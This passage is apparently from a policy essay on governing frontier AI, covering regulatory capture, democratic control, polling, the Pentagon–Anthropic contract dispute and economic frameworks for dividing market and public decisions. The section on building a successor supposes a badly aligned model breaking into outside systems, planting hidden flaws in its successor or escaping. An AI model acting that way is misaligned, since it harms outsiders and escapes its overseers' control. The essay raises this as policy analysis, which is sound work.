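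David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, holds the first view. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a strongly partisan article, quotes his attack on a proposed body that would test models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait in line for driving licences, and predicted that delays would help China while "pure regulatory capture" protected the incumbents. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes a related objection to Amodei's plan. He complains that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length without saying anything about how to control the officials who could shut it down.

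Delay is a reasonable worry when the main US testing agency has a budget of $10m. A larger staff and a legal deadline for decisions would reduce delays, although a deadline might lead officials to approve models before testing is finished. The two-stage rule from Guerreiro and colleagues also lets low-risk models go straight to market. Sacks compares the proposal with drug approval, which takes years, but much of that time is spent on clinical trials. AI tests can be much quicker, especially for narrow questions such as whether a model helps someone make a weapon.

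Le Pogam's objection is harder to dismiss, because an official with the power to stop a training run could use it to punish a company that had criticised the president or to help one that had donated money. Requiring officials to publish their reasons and letting companies appeal to the courts would make such abuse harder. So would letting states keep their own rules, because an industry would have to capture several governments at once. None of these measures would remove the danger, and officials could find it difficult to publish their reasons if a case involved a secret military use of AI.

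Westover and Sheffield worry more about lenient approvals, warning that under Amodei's plan "AI companies continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval." The history of the American laws gives this version of the objection some support. New York dropped its ban on unreasonably risky models and cut its fines, and California dropped the proposed state commission from SB 813. Lawmakers may have had good reasons for these changes, and the outcome alone does not prove that industry caused them. But a company that wanted only to burden its rivals would have little reason to support such mild rules.

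Regulatory capture also works differently when the regulated companies disagree. Car makers in the 1960s shared an interest in weak pollution controls. AI developers share some interests, such as low fines, but a developer that has already paid for embedded evaluators wants its rivals to pay for them too. A company may therefore have selfish reasons for supporting a rule that benefits the public. Lawmakers would do better to judge the rule by whether it protects outsiders, and whether a cheaper rule would protect them equally well, than by the company's motives.

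### What the rules cost small firms

The existing state laws put little burden on small companies. Training a model with 10^26 operations on Nvidia's H100 chips, which were widely used in 2024, would cost roughly $140m at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model uses far less computing power than that. A company that trains such a model but earns less than $500m a year has to report serious incidents but does not have to pay for the Illinois audit.

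These thresholds will cover more companies as computing power gets cheaper. Only a handful of models had exceeded 10^26 operations when Crowell & Moring wrote about the Illinois law, but the firm cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some of those models will be well behind the frontier by then. Legislators could raise the threshold, but the law would then not cover a model that needs less computing power to do the same dangerous things.

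Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI instead of particular models or uses. They point out that a model's abilities depend increasingly on the software around it and the computing power used to run it, so the size of its training run is a less reliable guide to its risk. They also argue that rules on uses can be as burdensome as rules on models, since every business that adopts AI has to comply with them. These businesses include clinics and law firms, which have fewer staff to handle the paperwork than a company like Google.

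Laws that regulate by company size can miss a small company that creates a large externality. The AI company Safe Superintelligence raised money at a valuation of $32bn in 2025 without a product on sale. If it trained a frontier model, it would not count as a large developer under the state laws, because their $500m threshold applies to revenue. A threshold based on spending on AI development would cover such a company and still exclude almost every start-up.

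Duties could also increase with the danger a model poses. A small developer could be excused from further duties if its model passes a simple test for weapons and hacking skills, but would face the same requirements as Anthropic or OpenAI if the model fails. Public funding for the first test would keep it from becoming a barrier to entry. Meeting the full requirements would be very expensive for a small developer, but the harm a model does to outsiders is no less serious when a small company made it.

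## What would democratic control of these decisions be?

Elected legislatures wrote the laws that now apply to frontier developers, so the public already has some control over AI safety. But those laws leave most of the important decisions to the firms. People who ask for more democratic control may want stricter laws, a public seat on Anthropic's board, or a government laboratory that does the work in Anthropic's place. Each would give the public power over different decisions, and some would work much faster than others.

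### Forms of control and their speed

| Form | Safety decisions it could make | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Rules for every developer, such as capability limits or minimum spending | Usually years, but weeks in an emergency |
| Accountable agency | Whether a particular model may be trained, used internally or released | Days to months, once it has powers and staff |
| Citizens' assembly | How much risk to accept, and for what benefit | About a year, after which a legislature has to act |
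| Referendum | One yes-or-no question, such as a ban | A year or more |
| Public directors or shares | One firm's safety budget, training plans and release dates | Days |
| Public ownership | Every decision of the publicly owned developer | Years to set up, then days |

The European Union took more than four years to get from its first proposal for an AI law to the first duties on general-purpose models. Legislatures can act faster in a crisis, as Congress did in 2008 when it passed a $700bn bank rescue within two weeks of the Treasury's request. Even at that speed, no legislature could examine every new model.

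An agency could act quickly, using powers the legislature had already given it. When a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, the US aviation regulator grounded the aircraft three days later under powers Congress had granted long before, though China and the European Union had already acted. Encode, an advocacy group, reports that a proposal for the US government to approve AI models before release, as it approves drugs, met opposition from free-market think tanks, industry-aligned advisers and some academics. How democratic such an agency would be depends on whether elected officials can change its mandate and whether outsiders can see and challenge its decisions.

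A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly chosen people who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly had 99 citizen members, who spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017, and a referendum followed in May 2018. That pace would suit a question that stays the same for years, such as how large a risk of catastrophe people would accept for faster medical progress. American state laws leave that question to each developer's safety framework. But an assembly could not decide anything in the 14 days that Anthropic plans to wait before it uses a new model in research.

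Referendums can stop a technology completely. In 1978, Austrians voted by 50.5 percent to 49.5 percent against opening a finished nuclear power station, and it has never produced electricity. The ballot did not include an option to approve the station with extra safety equipment.

A public director on a developer's board could see its plans before training began, which no customer can do. But the other directors could outvote a single public member, and owning shares without a board seat may give a government little influence. The US government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 without a board seat, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. At Anthropic, where the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the directors, a government would need special rights to control the board. A government that owned shares would also profit from faster growth, which might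 make it a less careful regulator.

Full public ownership would remove private shareholders but not the temptation to cut corners. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private facilities under US clean air and drinking water laws. The public facilities broke the rules more often, and regulators were less likely to punish them. A government laboratory racing a foreign one might behave the same way, and fewer people might be able to sue it.

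### Who is owed a say?

The simplest argument for democratic control is the all-affected principle, which holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Outsiders have a strong claim under this principle because they bear part of the risk without being customers.

Taken literally, the principle covers far too much. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the example of four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer will greatly affect all of them, but none is entitled to a vote on it. Robert Goodin accepted the principle in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) and concluded that nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything, because almost any decision might affect almost anyone.

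A narrower version of the principle avoids the first problem by covering only decisions that impose a risk of serious harm on people who have not agreed to that risk. Someone killed by an engineered virus loses something he had a right to, unlike a rejected suitor. This version would cover releasing a model that can help make a biological weapon, but not deciding how a chatbot should word its apologies. People could also have a say without having an equal vote. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that influence should be proportional to what each person has at stake.

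The second argument concerns power. In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that many American employers run private governments, meaning that they govern their workers much as a state governs its citizens but give them no standing to question decisions. AI developers have less of this power over their users, because most people can stop using a chatbot more easily than they can leave a job. The comparison fits better for outsiders who are affected by a developer's decisions and have no way to opt out.

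In *Power and AI*, the philosopher Seth Lazar asks three questions about any power over other people: what its holder uses it for, how they use it, and whether they are the right person to have it. A developer could choose sensible limits for its model, explain them publicly and apply them consistently, and still have no good answer to the third question. Better conduct would not provide one, because the question is about who should decide.

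### Objections, and some replies

Johannes Himmelreich's *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023) opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. He doubts that a private firm's design choices need democratic approval the way laws do, since firms cannot coerce people as states can. He also thinks new forms of participation would duplicate existing legislatures and agencies. Participation takes time and money, so people with plenty of both would have the most influence. Participants could also overlook the interests of people who did not take part.

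These are good reasons not to hold a public vote on how a model answers questions. They are weaker reasons to oppose control by a legislature or an agency, and Himmelreich himself recommends making administrative bodies more democratic. His point about coercion also seems weaker for catastrophic risk, because a developer can expose people to a danger they cannot refuse, even though it cannot arrest them.

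Another objection is that voters know little about AI and have little reason to learn, since one vote almost never decides an election. The usual reply is that voters or an assembly can judge how much risk is worth taking, while specialists estimate the risk of a particular model. This division is imperfect because specialists disagree about the risk by a factor of ten or more, so an official who chooses which specialists to believe also partly decides the policy.

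Elected politicians may also neglect dangers that will arrive after they leave office. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) found good evidence that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, even though a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. A politician who funded AI safety research might therefore get no credit for preventing a disaster. Legislatures can partly counter this by fixing an agency's budget for several years or giving its head a long term. Firms also think short-term, especially when they need to raise money.

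The hardest objection to democratic control is that many of the people affected have no vote. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population, so an American election leaves out most of the people whom an American model could harm, as well as everyone not yet born. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, but the office can only advise and investigate. Still, democratic control should be compared with control by the firms. In the earlier example, an $800bn developer counted about one four-thousandth of the American lives at stake. A Congress that counted all of them would take account of roughly 4,000 times as much of the loss as the developer does, even if it ignored the other 96 percent of humanity.

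### What voters say they want

American opinion in 2026 favoured more caution. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a Pew finding from that February that 63 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. The essay relied on an AI agent to find these figures, so they deserve some caution, but the gap is too wide for a small error to matter.

*What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* from the polling firm Verasight (2026) surveyed 2,840 registered voters and checked their registration against commercial voter files, which made it possible to compare people who voted in the 2024 elections with those who did not. Those who voted were more sceptical of AI and more in favour of regulating it. If that holds generally, politicians who want to be re-elected have more reason to regulate AI than polls of all adults suggest.

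Poll results depend heavily on how the question is worded. *New Polling*, from the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), reports that 81 percent of voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred "regulatory guardrails" and 6 percent preferred no regulation. In the most closely contested House districts, the figures were 81 and 8 percent. "Guardrails" sounds harmless, and the alternative was no regulation at all, so someone who wanted only a labelling requirement would have counted among the 81 percent.

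A better question includes a downside of safety rules. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. That is stronger evidence that people would accept some delay, although Gallup did not specify how long it would be. Someone who would wait three months for a better-tested model might object to the 51 extra months that Gan's common rule would take.

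People can also want rules without trusting those who write them. When Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 59 percent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. These answers fit an independent agency or outside auditors better than they fit public ownership.

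Opinion on AI's wider effects is less settled. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a preprint, finds that many people fear for their jobs while a majority seems optimistic about AI overall, and that answers vary with age and how the survey frames the question.

Even a clear majority may not get its way. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argues that President Trump's order against state AI laws gave the industry one of its priorities despite opposition from voters and almost all of Congress. Money is one possible reason. Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* describes campaign funds that technology leaders set up to elect candidates who favour AI, and two rival funds that former members of Congress set up to elect supporters of stricter rules. Another is that few people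 choose a candidate because of AI, since even a voter who wants slower development may care more about rent.

### Why voters may reject a trial

Opinion could also change as people learn how AI affects them personally. *When the Middle Class Undermines Progress* (Anna Denisenko and Konstantin Sonin, 2026) models a vote on rules that would help AI spread but might disrupt jobs. Uncertainty can make voters reject such rules because each fears being one of the losers, but more detailed information can also reduce support.

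Suppose, with invented numbers, that relaxing the rules would make 40 of every 100 voters $2,000 richer and the other 60 $1,000 poorer, and nobody knows which group they are in. Each voter expects to gain $200 on average, so all of them might vote in favour. Then a small trial shows which jobs AI will replace. The 60 losers now know who they are, and they vote the proposal down. If voters had expected this, supporters of the proposal would have had good reason to oppose the trial.

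Denisenko and Sonin find this kind of resistance to regulatory sandboxes, which are limited trials under official supervision. The two-stage rule that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend also starts with a limited trial, so it might be hard to pass even if it is good policy. In Denisenko and Sonin's model, a larger middle class also makes reform harder, and compensating the losers wins the most political support when the welfare case for it is weakest.

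The model is about jobs and income, so it does not predict how people would vote on the risk of a catastrophe. In a real election, though, people vote on both issues at once. A candidate who promises to slow AI down may win the votes of people who fear unemployment, and the resulting law may protect their jobs without making any AI system safer.

### What public input has changed

Developers have tried asking the public directly. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot, which is a list of principles the developer uses to train the model. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on one another's statements, and the researchers turned those with broad support into principles. About half of the ideas in the public's version overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution,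 but the public's version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility.

Anthropic then trained two small models, one on each constitution. They performed about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories the researchers measured. The experiment showed that a developer could use public input without making its model less capable. The project had only a small effect on Anthropic's product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights.

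In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in several countries about how its models should behave. It compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behaviour it wants, and changed some passages where the two differed. Belgium held a more traditional assembly in 2024, when 60 randomly chosen residents spent three weekends discussing AI and sent non-binding recommendations to European politicians.

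In all these cases, the organisers chose the questions. Anthropic's participants could influence how Claude talks about disability, but nobody asked them whether Anthropic should train a more capable Claude, how much computing power to devote to safety, or when to use a new model internally. Developers consulted the public on the decisions they had least to lose by sharing. An assembly with real influence over safety investment would need to set its own agenda and have a right to see unreleased test results. The developer or a regulator would also have to promise in advance to act on its conclusions or explain why not.

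### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

The sharpest conflict so far between an elected government and a developer's usage limits was over what the US military could do with Claude. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts. In July 2025, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200m. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

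That autumn, the department insisted on using Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that keeps a company out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to justify together, because the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that Claude is essential to it.

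Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Formal designations under two statutes followed in early March. On 4 March, the official who had written the memo justifying the designation emailed Amodei new contract language and said they were "very close".

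Anthropic went to court in California and in Washington, D.C. on 9 March, challenging one designation in each. Later that month, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the government's measures, writing that the department "could just stop using Claude", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reported. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and misused a statute about an "adversary" who might sabotage military systems.

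The appeals court in Washington reached a different result under the other statute. In April, it weighed the financial harm to one company against the military's need for AI during a war, and refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this statute covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, and that the majority did not think it required a bad motive. The judges saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

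The two courts also emphasised different facts. Lin noted that the two limits existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic could not watch, change or shut down a model once the military had installed it. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority in Washington pointed out that Anthropic trains some restrictions into Claude, and worried that a defence system might "fail to engage" when the military needed it. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Anthropic cannot alter an installed model but could train the next one to refuse. However, the military tests each new model before using it, and those tests should reveal many such refusals.

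The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the wider boycott no longer stands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018.

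### Was the Pentagon's demand a democratic decision?

Hegseth presented the designation as democratic control. He wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This is a harsher version of Lazar's third question, and it has some force, because voters chose Trump and can punish his party, while nobody outside Anthropic chose Amodei. Thayer (2026), who supports the designation, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

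But a purchase is a contract, even when the buyer works for an elected president. If the department had simply bought another model, it would have been choosing for itself, as any customer does, and Lin confirmed that it was free to do so. Anthropic also had no veto over military policy. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Anthropic would have had something closer to a veto if it had been the only supplier, or if every frontier developer had refused together.

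The designation and the boycott were different, because only a government can impose them. They were collective decisions in that they used public authority, but whether they were under democratic control depends largely on whether Congress had authorised them. Lin found that it had not authorised the actions before her. The majority of the court in Washington found sufficient authority in the other statute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had been worried about sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its products. Frazier (2026) argues similarly in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the court relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words pointed to other threats.

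The dispute also makes safety investment riskier for developers. By keeping its two limits, Anthropic gave up revenue to make its AI less harmful, and it told the court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. An ordinary customer who dislikes a safeguard can only stop buying, but the government also tried to stop other companies from buying. Henderson warned that a contractor must now agree to the Secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". Other developers considering such a limit have to allow for that risk as well as the lost sale.

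Congress could settle the argument more democratically by voting on the two uses themselves. A statute could, for example, permit AI surveillance of Americans under a judge's supervision, or prohibit weapons that choose their own human targets. The Pentagon already has a policy requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it can change that policy itself. Until Congress acts, "all lawful uses" includes any use that legislators have not yet forbidden.

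## Where should the line between market and collective decisions run?

Anthropic treated its two limits on Claude as terms of a sale, while Hegseth treated them as a matter for the elected government. The same disagreement can arise over any safety decision that puts people other than the buyer at risk. Economists and lawyers have proposed choosing between the market and collective decision by comparing the costs of each. Some philosophers reply that cost is the wrong measure for certain goods.

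### When bargaining is enough

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, the economist Ronald Coase (1960) argued that people tend to ask how to restrain whoever causes a harm and overlook the harm that restraint does. One of his examples is a confectioner whose noisy machinery disturbed the doctor next door. Silencing the machines would help the doctor but hurt the confectioner, so the problem was to avoid the more serious harm. Similarly, a ban on testing hacking agents would protect companies like Hugging Face, but some of the software flaws those agents find would go undiscovered.

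Coase showed that neighbours can sometimes settle such conflicts without a regulator. Suppose a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and a third steer would destroy another $3 of crops a year. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, he will keep the third steer only if it earns him more than $3. If he doesn't have to pay, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give it up, so keeping it still costs him $3. He makes the same choice either way, and the law affects only who pays whom. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) points out that the result is not exact, because whoever holds the right is richer for it and may bargain differently.

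The argument requires clear rights and costless bargaining, and Coase called the second assumption "very unrealistic". People have to find one another, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. A travel agency and a developer can do this easily because there are only two of them, already discussing a price. The 30 million outsiders in the $20m example cannot. If finding and billing each of them cost a dollar, that would use up the whole $30m benefit.

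Coase thought government regulation might well do better than bargaining when smoke affects a whole city. But he also described regulators as fallible, open to political pressure and free from competition. If every remedy costs more than the harm, the best choice is to do nothing. He believed that economists generally overestimated the advantages of regulation, but said they could not use this belief to decide where the boundary should be and had to study how markets, firms and governments handle such problems in practice.

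### The cost of deciding together

*The Calculus of Consent*, by Buchanan and Tullock, gives a more general rule. For each activity, a person should compare the burdens of letting everyone act alone, making a voluntary agreement, and deciding collectively. The colour of a colleague's car may annoy you, but you would probably rather put up with it than let the government choose everyone's car, including yours. The few owners of a site for a shopping centre can agree on a joint plan. Drivers can't negotiate at every junction, so they need public traffic lights. An externality therefore justifies a collective decision only if deciding collectively is less burdensome than the other two options.

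Collective decisions have two drawbacks of their own. Buchanan and Tullock's chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* plots both against the number of people who must agree. The first is the harm a person expects from decisions that go against them. It is high when any single member can act for the whole group and falls to zero at unanimity, when everyone has a veto. The second is the time and effort needed to reach agreement. This rises slowly at first, because the group can replace a member who demands too much, then steeply near unanimity, because each person's consent becomes essential and anyone can hold out for a better deal. The best rule is the one that minimizes the sum of the two.

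The figures below are invented, for a group of 100 people.

| People who must agree | Expected harm from others' decisions | Cost of reaching agreement | Total cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 25 | $60 | $3 | $63 |
| 51 | $35 | $8 | $43 |
| 67 | $20 | $15 | $35 |
| 90 | $5 | $45 | $50 |
| 100 | $0 | $200 | $200 |

The best voting rule in this example requires 67 people to agree, and Buchanan and Tullock find nothing special about 51 percent. If leaving the activity to private choice would cost each person $40, a collective decision is worthwhile under the 67-person rule but not under a simple majority, which would cost each person $43. People therefore can't decide whether to make something a collective decision until they know what the voting rule will be.

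A frontier developer's power to release a dangerous model resembles the top row, because one firm's actions can affect everyone. Buchanan and Tullock think private action is normally much less dangerous than that, because property rights limit what people can do to one another. But those limits are weak for a firm that could cause $5tn of harm and pay only $800bn. At the other extreme, giving every person a veto over every new model would stop AI development.

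An agency lies between these extremes. It can decide with little effort because few people have to agree, but the public suffers from its bad decisions. Buchanan and Tullock note in *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter, that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if only the effort of deciding mattered. They suggest reducing the danger by making laws general, so that a decision-maker cannot single people out. A rule that every frontier model must pass the same test is safer in this respect than a power to designate one company, which the Pentagon used against Anthropic.

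Buchanan and Tullock assume that people choose the rules before they know which side of later decisions they will be on. This describes AI policy poorly, since a developer's shareholders already know that a strict rule would cost them money. Buchanan and Tullock accept that their reasoning has little relevance where one group can expect to dominate permanently.

### Consent, compensation or a ban on sale

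Calabresi and Melamed explain that the law must settle both who has a right and how that right is protected. It can require anyone who wants the right to buy it at a price the holder accepts. It can allow others to take or damage what the holder has if they pay compensation set by a court or another public body. Or it can forbid the holder to sell the right at all. The law often combines these methods. For example, a homeowner can refuse a private buyer's offer, but must accept compensation if the government needs the land for a road, and cannot make a valid sale while drunk.

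Requiring consent lets people judge for themselves what something is worth, but it often fails when many people are involved. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 for a park, making it worth $10m. The land belongs to 1,000 owners who value their plots at $8,000 each, or $8m in total. Everyone could gain from a sale, but some owners may hold out for more than $10,000, and some townspeople may pretend not to want the park so that others will pay for it. The government can solve both problems by setting a price for the land and taxing the town, but an owner who really valued a plot at $12,000 would lose out.

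Accidents cause a similar problem, because a driver cannot negotiate in advance with everyone he might hit. AI developers cannot negotiate in advance with most outsiders either, so compensation has to replace consent. When it is unclear whether a risk is worth taking, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost on whoever is best placed to compare its benefits with its harms. In AI that is usually the developer, which has the test results and chooses the safeguards.

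A ban on sale may be better when a transaction would harm third parties so much that no buyer would pay the full cost, since calculating the price would then waste money. A ban can also make sense when nobody can put an acceptable price on the harm, or when people cannot judge their own interests, as with many restrictions on minors. But Calabresi and Melamed warn that a ban may benefit a different group from the one it is said to protect. Rules that preserve open space in the name of the poor, for example, may mainly make suburban housing more expensive. A ban on unlicensed AI could similarly protect established developers as well as the public.

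### What money should not decide

In *Money and commodities (excerpt from spheres of justice)*, Walzer asks first what money can buy and then who should have it. *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), a blogger's summary of the chapter, lists some exchanges that Walzer thinks societies block. People may not sell their votes or other human beings, officials may not sell their decisions, and nobody may buy their way out of jury duty. Allowing these sales would let money control parts of life that should follow other principles, even if both parties were pleased.

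Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that goods differ in how people should value them as well as in how much. Customers influence a market mostly by taking their money elsewhere, which works well for ordinary products. But citizens should be able to argue about political goods and have others respond, and they can't do that through prices.

On this view, permission to expose strangers to a deadly risk looks more like political power than a commodity. Suppose a developer were rich enough to compensate every victim of a disaster in full. An economist might be satisfied, since the developer would have a strong financial incentive to take care. Walzer or Anderson could still object that the developer had bought power over other people that should have required their consent.

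Walzer's method of sorting goods is disputed. Waldron (1995), in *Money and Complex Equality*, argues that Walzer misunderstands how money affects the meaning of goods, and that people should question those meanings instead of taking them as given. Relying on accepted meanings is even harder with AI, because societies have no settled understanding of what a companion chatbot is for. The method also cannot determine how much safety to require. A legislature that refuses to put a price on life still has to choose, for example, between four and eight weeks of testing.

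Michael Sandel's argument in *The moral limits of markets* (2012) depends less on shared meanings. He argues that being poor is a greater disadvantage when money governs access to health care, political influence and safe neighbourhoods. If developers offered their best safeguards only with paid accounts, for example, children using free accounts would be in more danger. In *Noxious Markets*, Satz draws on economic and moral concerns. She considers whether people in a market are vulnerable or poorly informed, and how badly the outcome could harm them or society.

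### Five questions

The contract, consumer protection and public goods arguments can be combined into a test that tries the least intrusive remedies first.

1. **Do the risks fall on the parties?** If they do, a contract may be enough. If they fall on outsiders, the parties' consent settles nothing, and the next thing to consider is compensation.
2. **Do those parties understand the risks?** If they do, and can refuse the deal, the law should enforce what they agreed. If they don't, they need consumer protection.
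3. **Can the injurer pay afterwards?** If it can, and victims can prove their claims, liability gives it a reason to take care. If it can't, someone has to require precautions or pay for them in advance.
4. **Can anyone be excluded from the protection?** If so, those who want it can buy it for themselves. If not, it is a public good and will need a rule or public money.
5. **Is the harm reversible?** If it is, the authorities can usually wait for evidence and correct mistakes. If it isn't, they may have to act before they have proof.

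The fifth question matters even when the earlier answers favour the market, because a developer may be able to compensate a family for a death but cannot reverse it. Bryan and Teodoridis cite theoretical work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman on harms that are irreversible and likely to occur in many industries at once. If a tax cannot vary by industry, a government may do best to limit a technology in high-risk industries until its use in safer industries has shown that the harm is unlikely. For example, a nuclear power station would adopt AI only after AI had proved controllable elsewhere.

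The test applies to each risk, not each product, since one chatbot can give its buyer bad advice and also help a criminal attack someone else. Even if all the answers support a public decision, by Buchanan and Tullock's comparison the public remedy must still cost less than the harm it prevents.

### Four decisions

The table shows how the test would divide responsibility for four decisions.

| Decision | Left to the firm | Left to the courts | Decided publicly |
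|---|---|---|---|
| A travel firm's booking chatbot | Choice of model, testing and acceptable error rate | Contract disputes and travellers' claims | Only general laws on contracts and false claims |
| A companion chatbot for minors | Features, price and how to meet the required standard | Compensation and claims of defective design | Minimum protections, age limits and which contract terms are void |
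| Safeguards against biological misuse | Choice of methods and any protection above the minimum | Negligence claims, up to what the firm can pay | The minimum level, who may have access, and research funding |
| Using a new model to build its successor | Research aims, and all use below a capability threshold | Damages for break-ins, and protection for employees who report dangers | The threshold, the waiting period and whether use above the threshold may go ahead |

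Most of the risk from the booking chatbot falls on the agency, as long as travellers can make the agency pay for the chatbot's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. A wrong booking can also usually be reversed. The answer would change if criminals could hijack the chatbot to attack other companies, because that risk would fall on outsiders.

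Companion chatbots fail the test's second question, because children cannot reliably judge the risk and their parents rarely see the conversations. A developer can protect one child's account without protecting another's, so this safety is not a public good. The case for public rules is that children cannot consent to the risk and that the harm could be death, which is irreversible. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. It also lets injured users sue.

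A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025 would go further and ban AI companions for minors. Which approach is better depends on how many children these chatbots harm, how many they help, and whether safeguards work. A ban would be easier to justify if no safeguard worked. In either case, the law should stop developers from using their standard terms to escape liability to children.

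**Biological misuse.** The possible victims are not parties to the sale, the developer could not pay for the damage from a pandemic, nobody can be excluded from the protection, and deaths cannot be reversed. Every answer therefore supports a public minimum. The minimum has to apply to all sufficiently capable models, including open ones, because a criminal needs only one that will help. Calabresi and Melamed's ban on sale also fits this case, since a developer should not be able to sell dangerous assistance to anonymous buyers at any price.

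Coase pointed out that restraining a harmful activity also causes harm. A filter that blocks questions about viruses will also block some from vaccine researchers, and people also die when a vaccine is delayed. A public body could let verified laboratories use the full model and leave developers to find filters that block fewer legitimate questions. Developers know more than a public body about how their filters work, but they have no special authority to decide how much pandemic risk everyone else should bear.

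**Building a successor.** The decision to build a successor model involves no customer, so contracts and consumer protection do not apply. If the new model is badly aligned, it might break into outside systems or introduce hidden flaws into the next model. Some of that harm would be small and could be compensated, as at Hugging Face. The developer could not pay for the worst of it, and might be unable to reverse it if the model had escaped. The case for public control is strong in principle, but less certain than for biological misuse because people agree less about how likely the harm is and how to test for it.

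A legislature could not approve each use of a model in research, so it would have to set a threshold and delegate decisions to an agency. Work below the threshold would need no permission. The agency could adopt a version of Acemoglu and Lensman's idea, letting a new model write documentation and find bugs before allowing it to design training methods for its successor. This delay would also hold back any safety research the model could do, which is a reason to let evaluators shorten the wait when tests go well.

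### Who pays for the $20m safeguard?

The remedies can also work together on a single safeguard. In the earlier example, contracts with business customers would cover $8m of the $20m cost, and effective consumer protection another $7m. The remaining $5m can come only from the benefit to outsiders.

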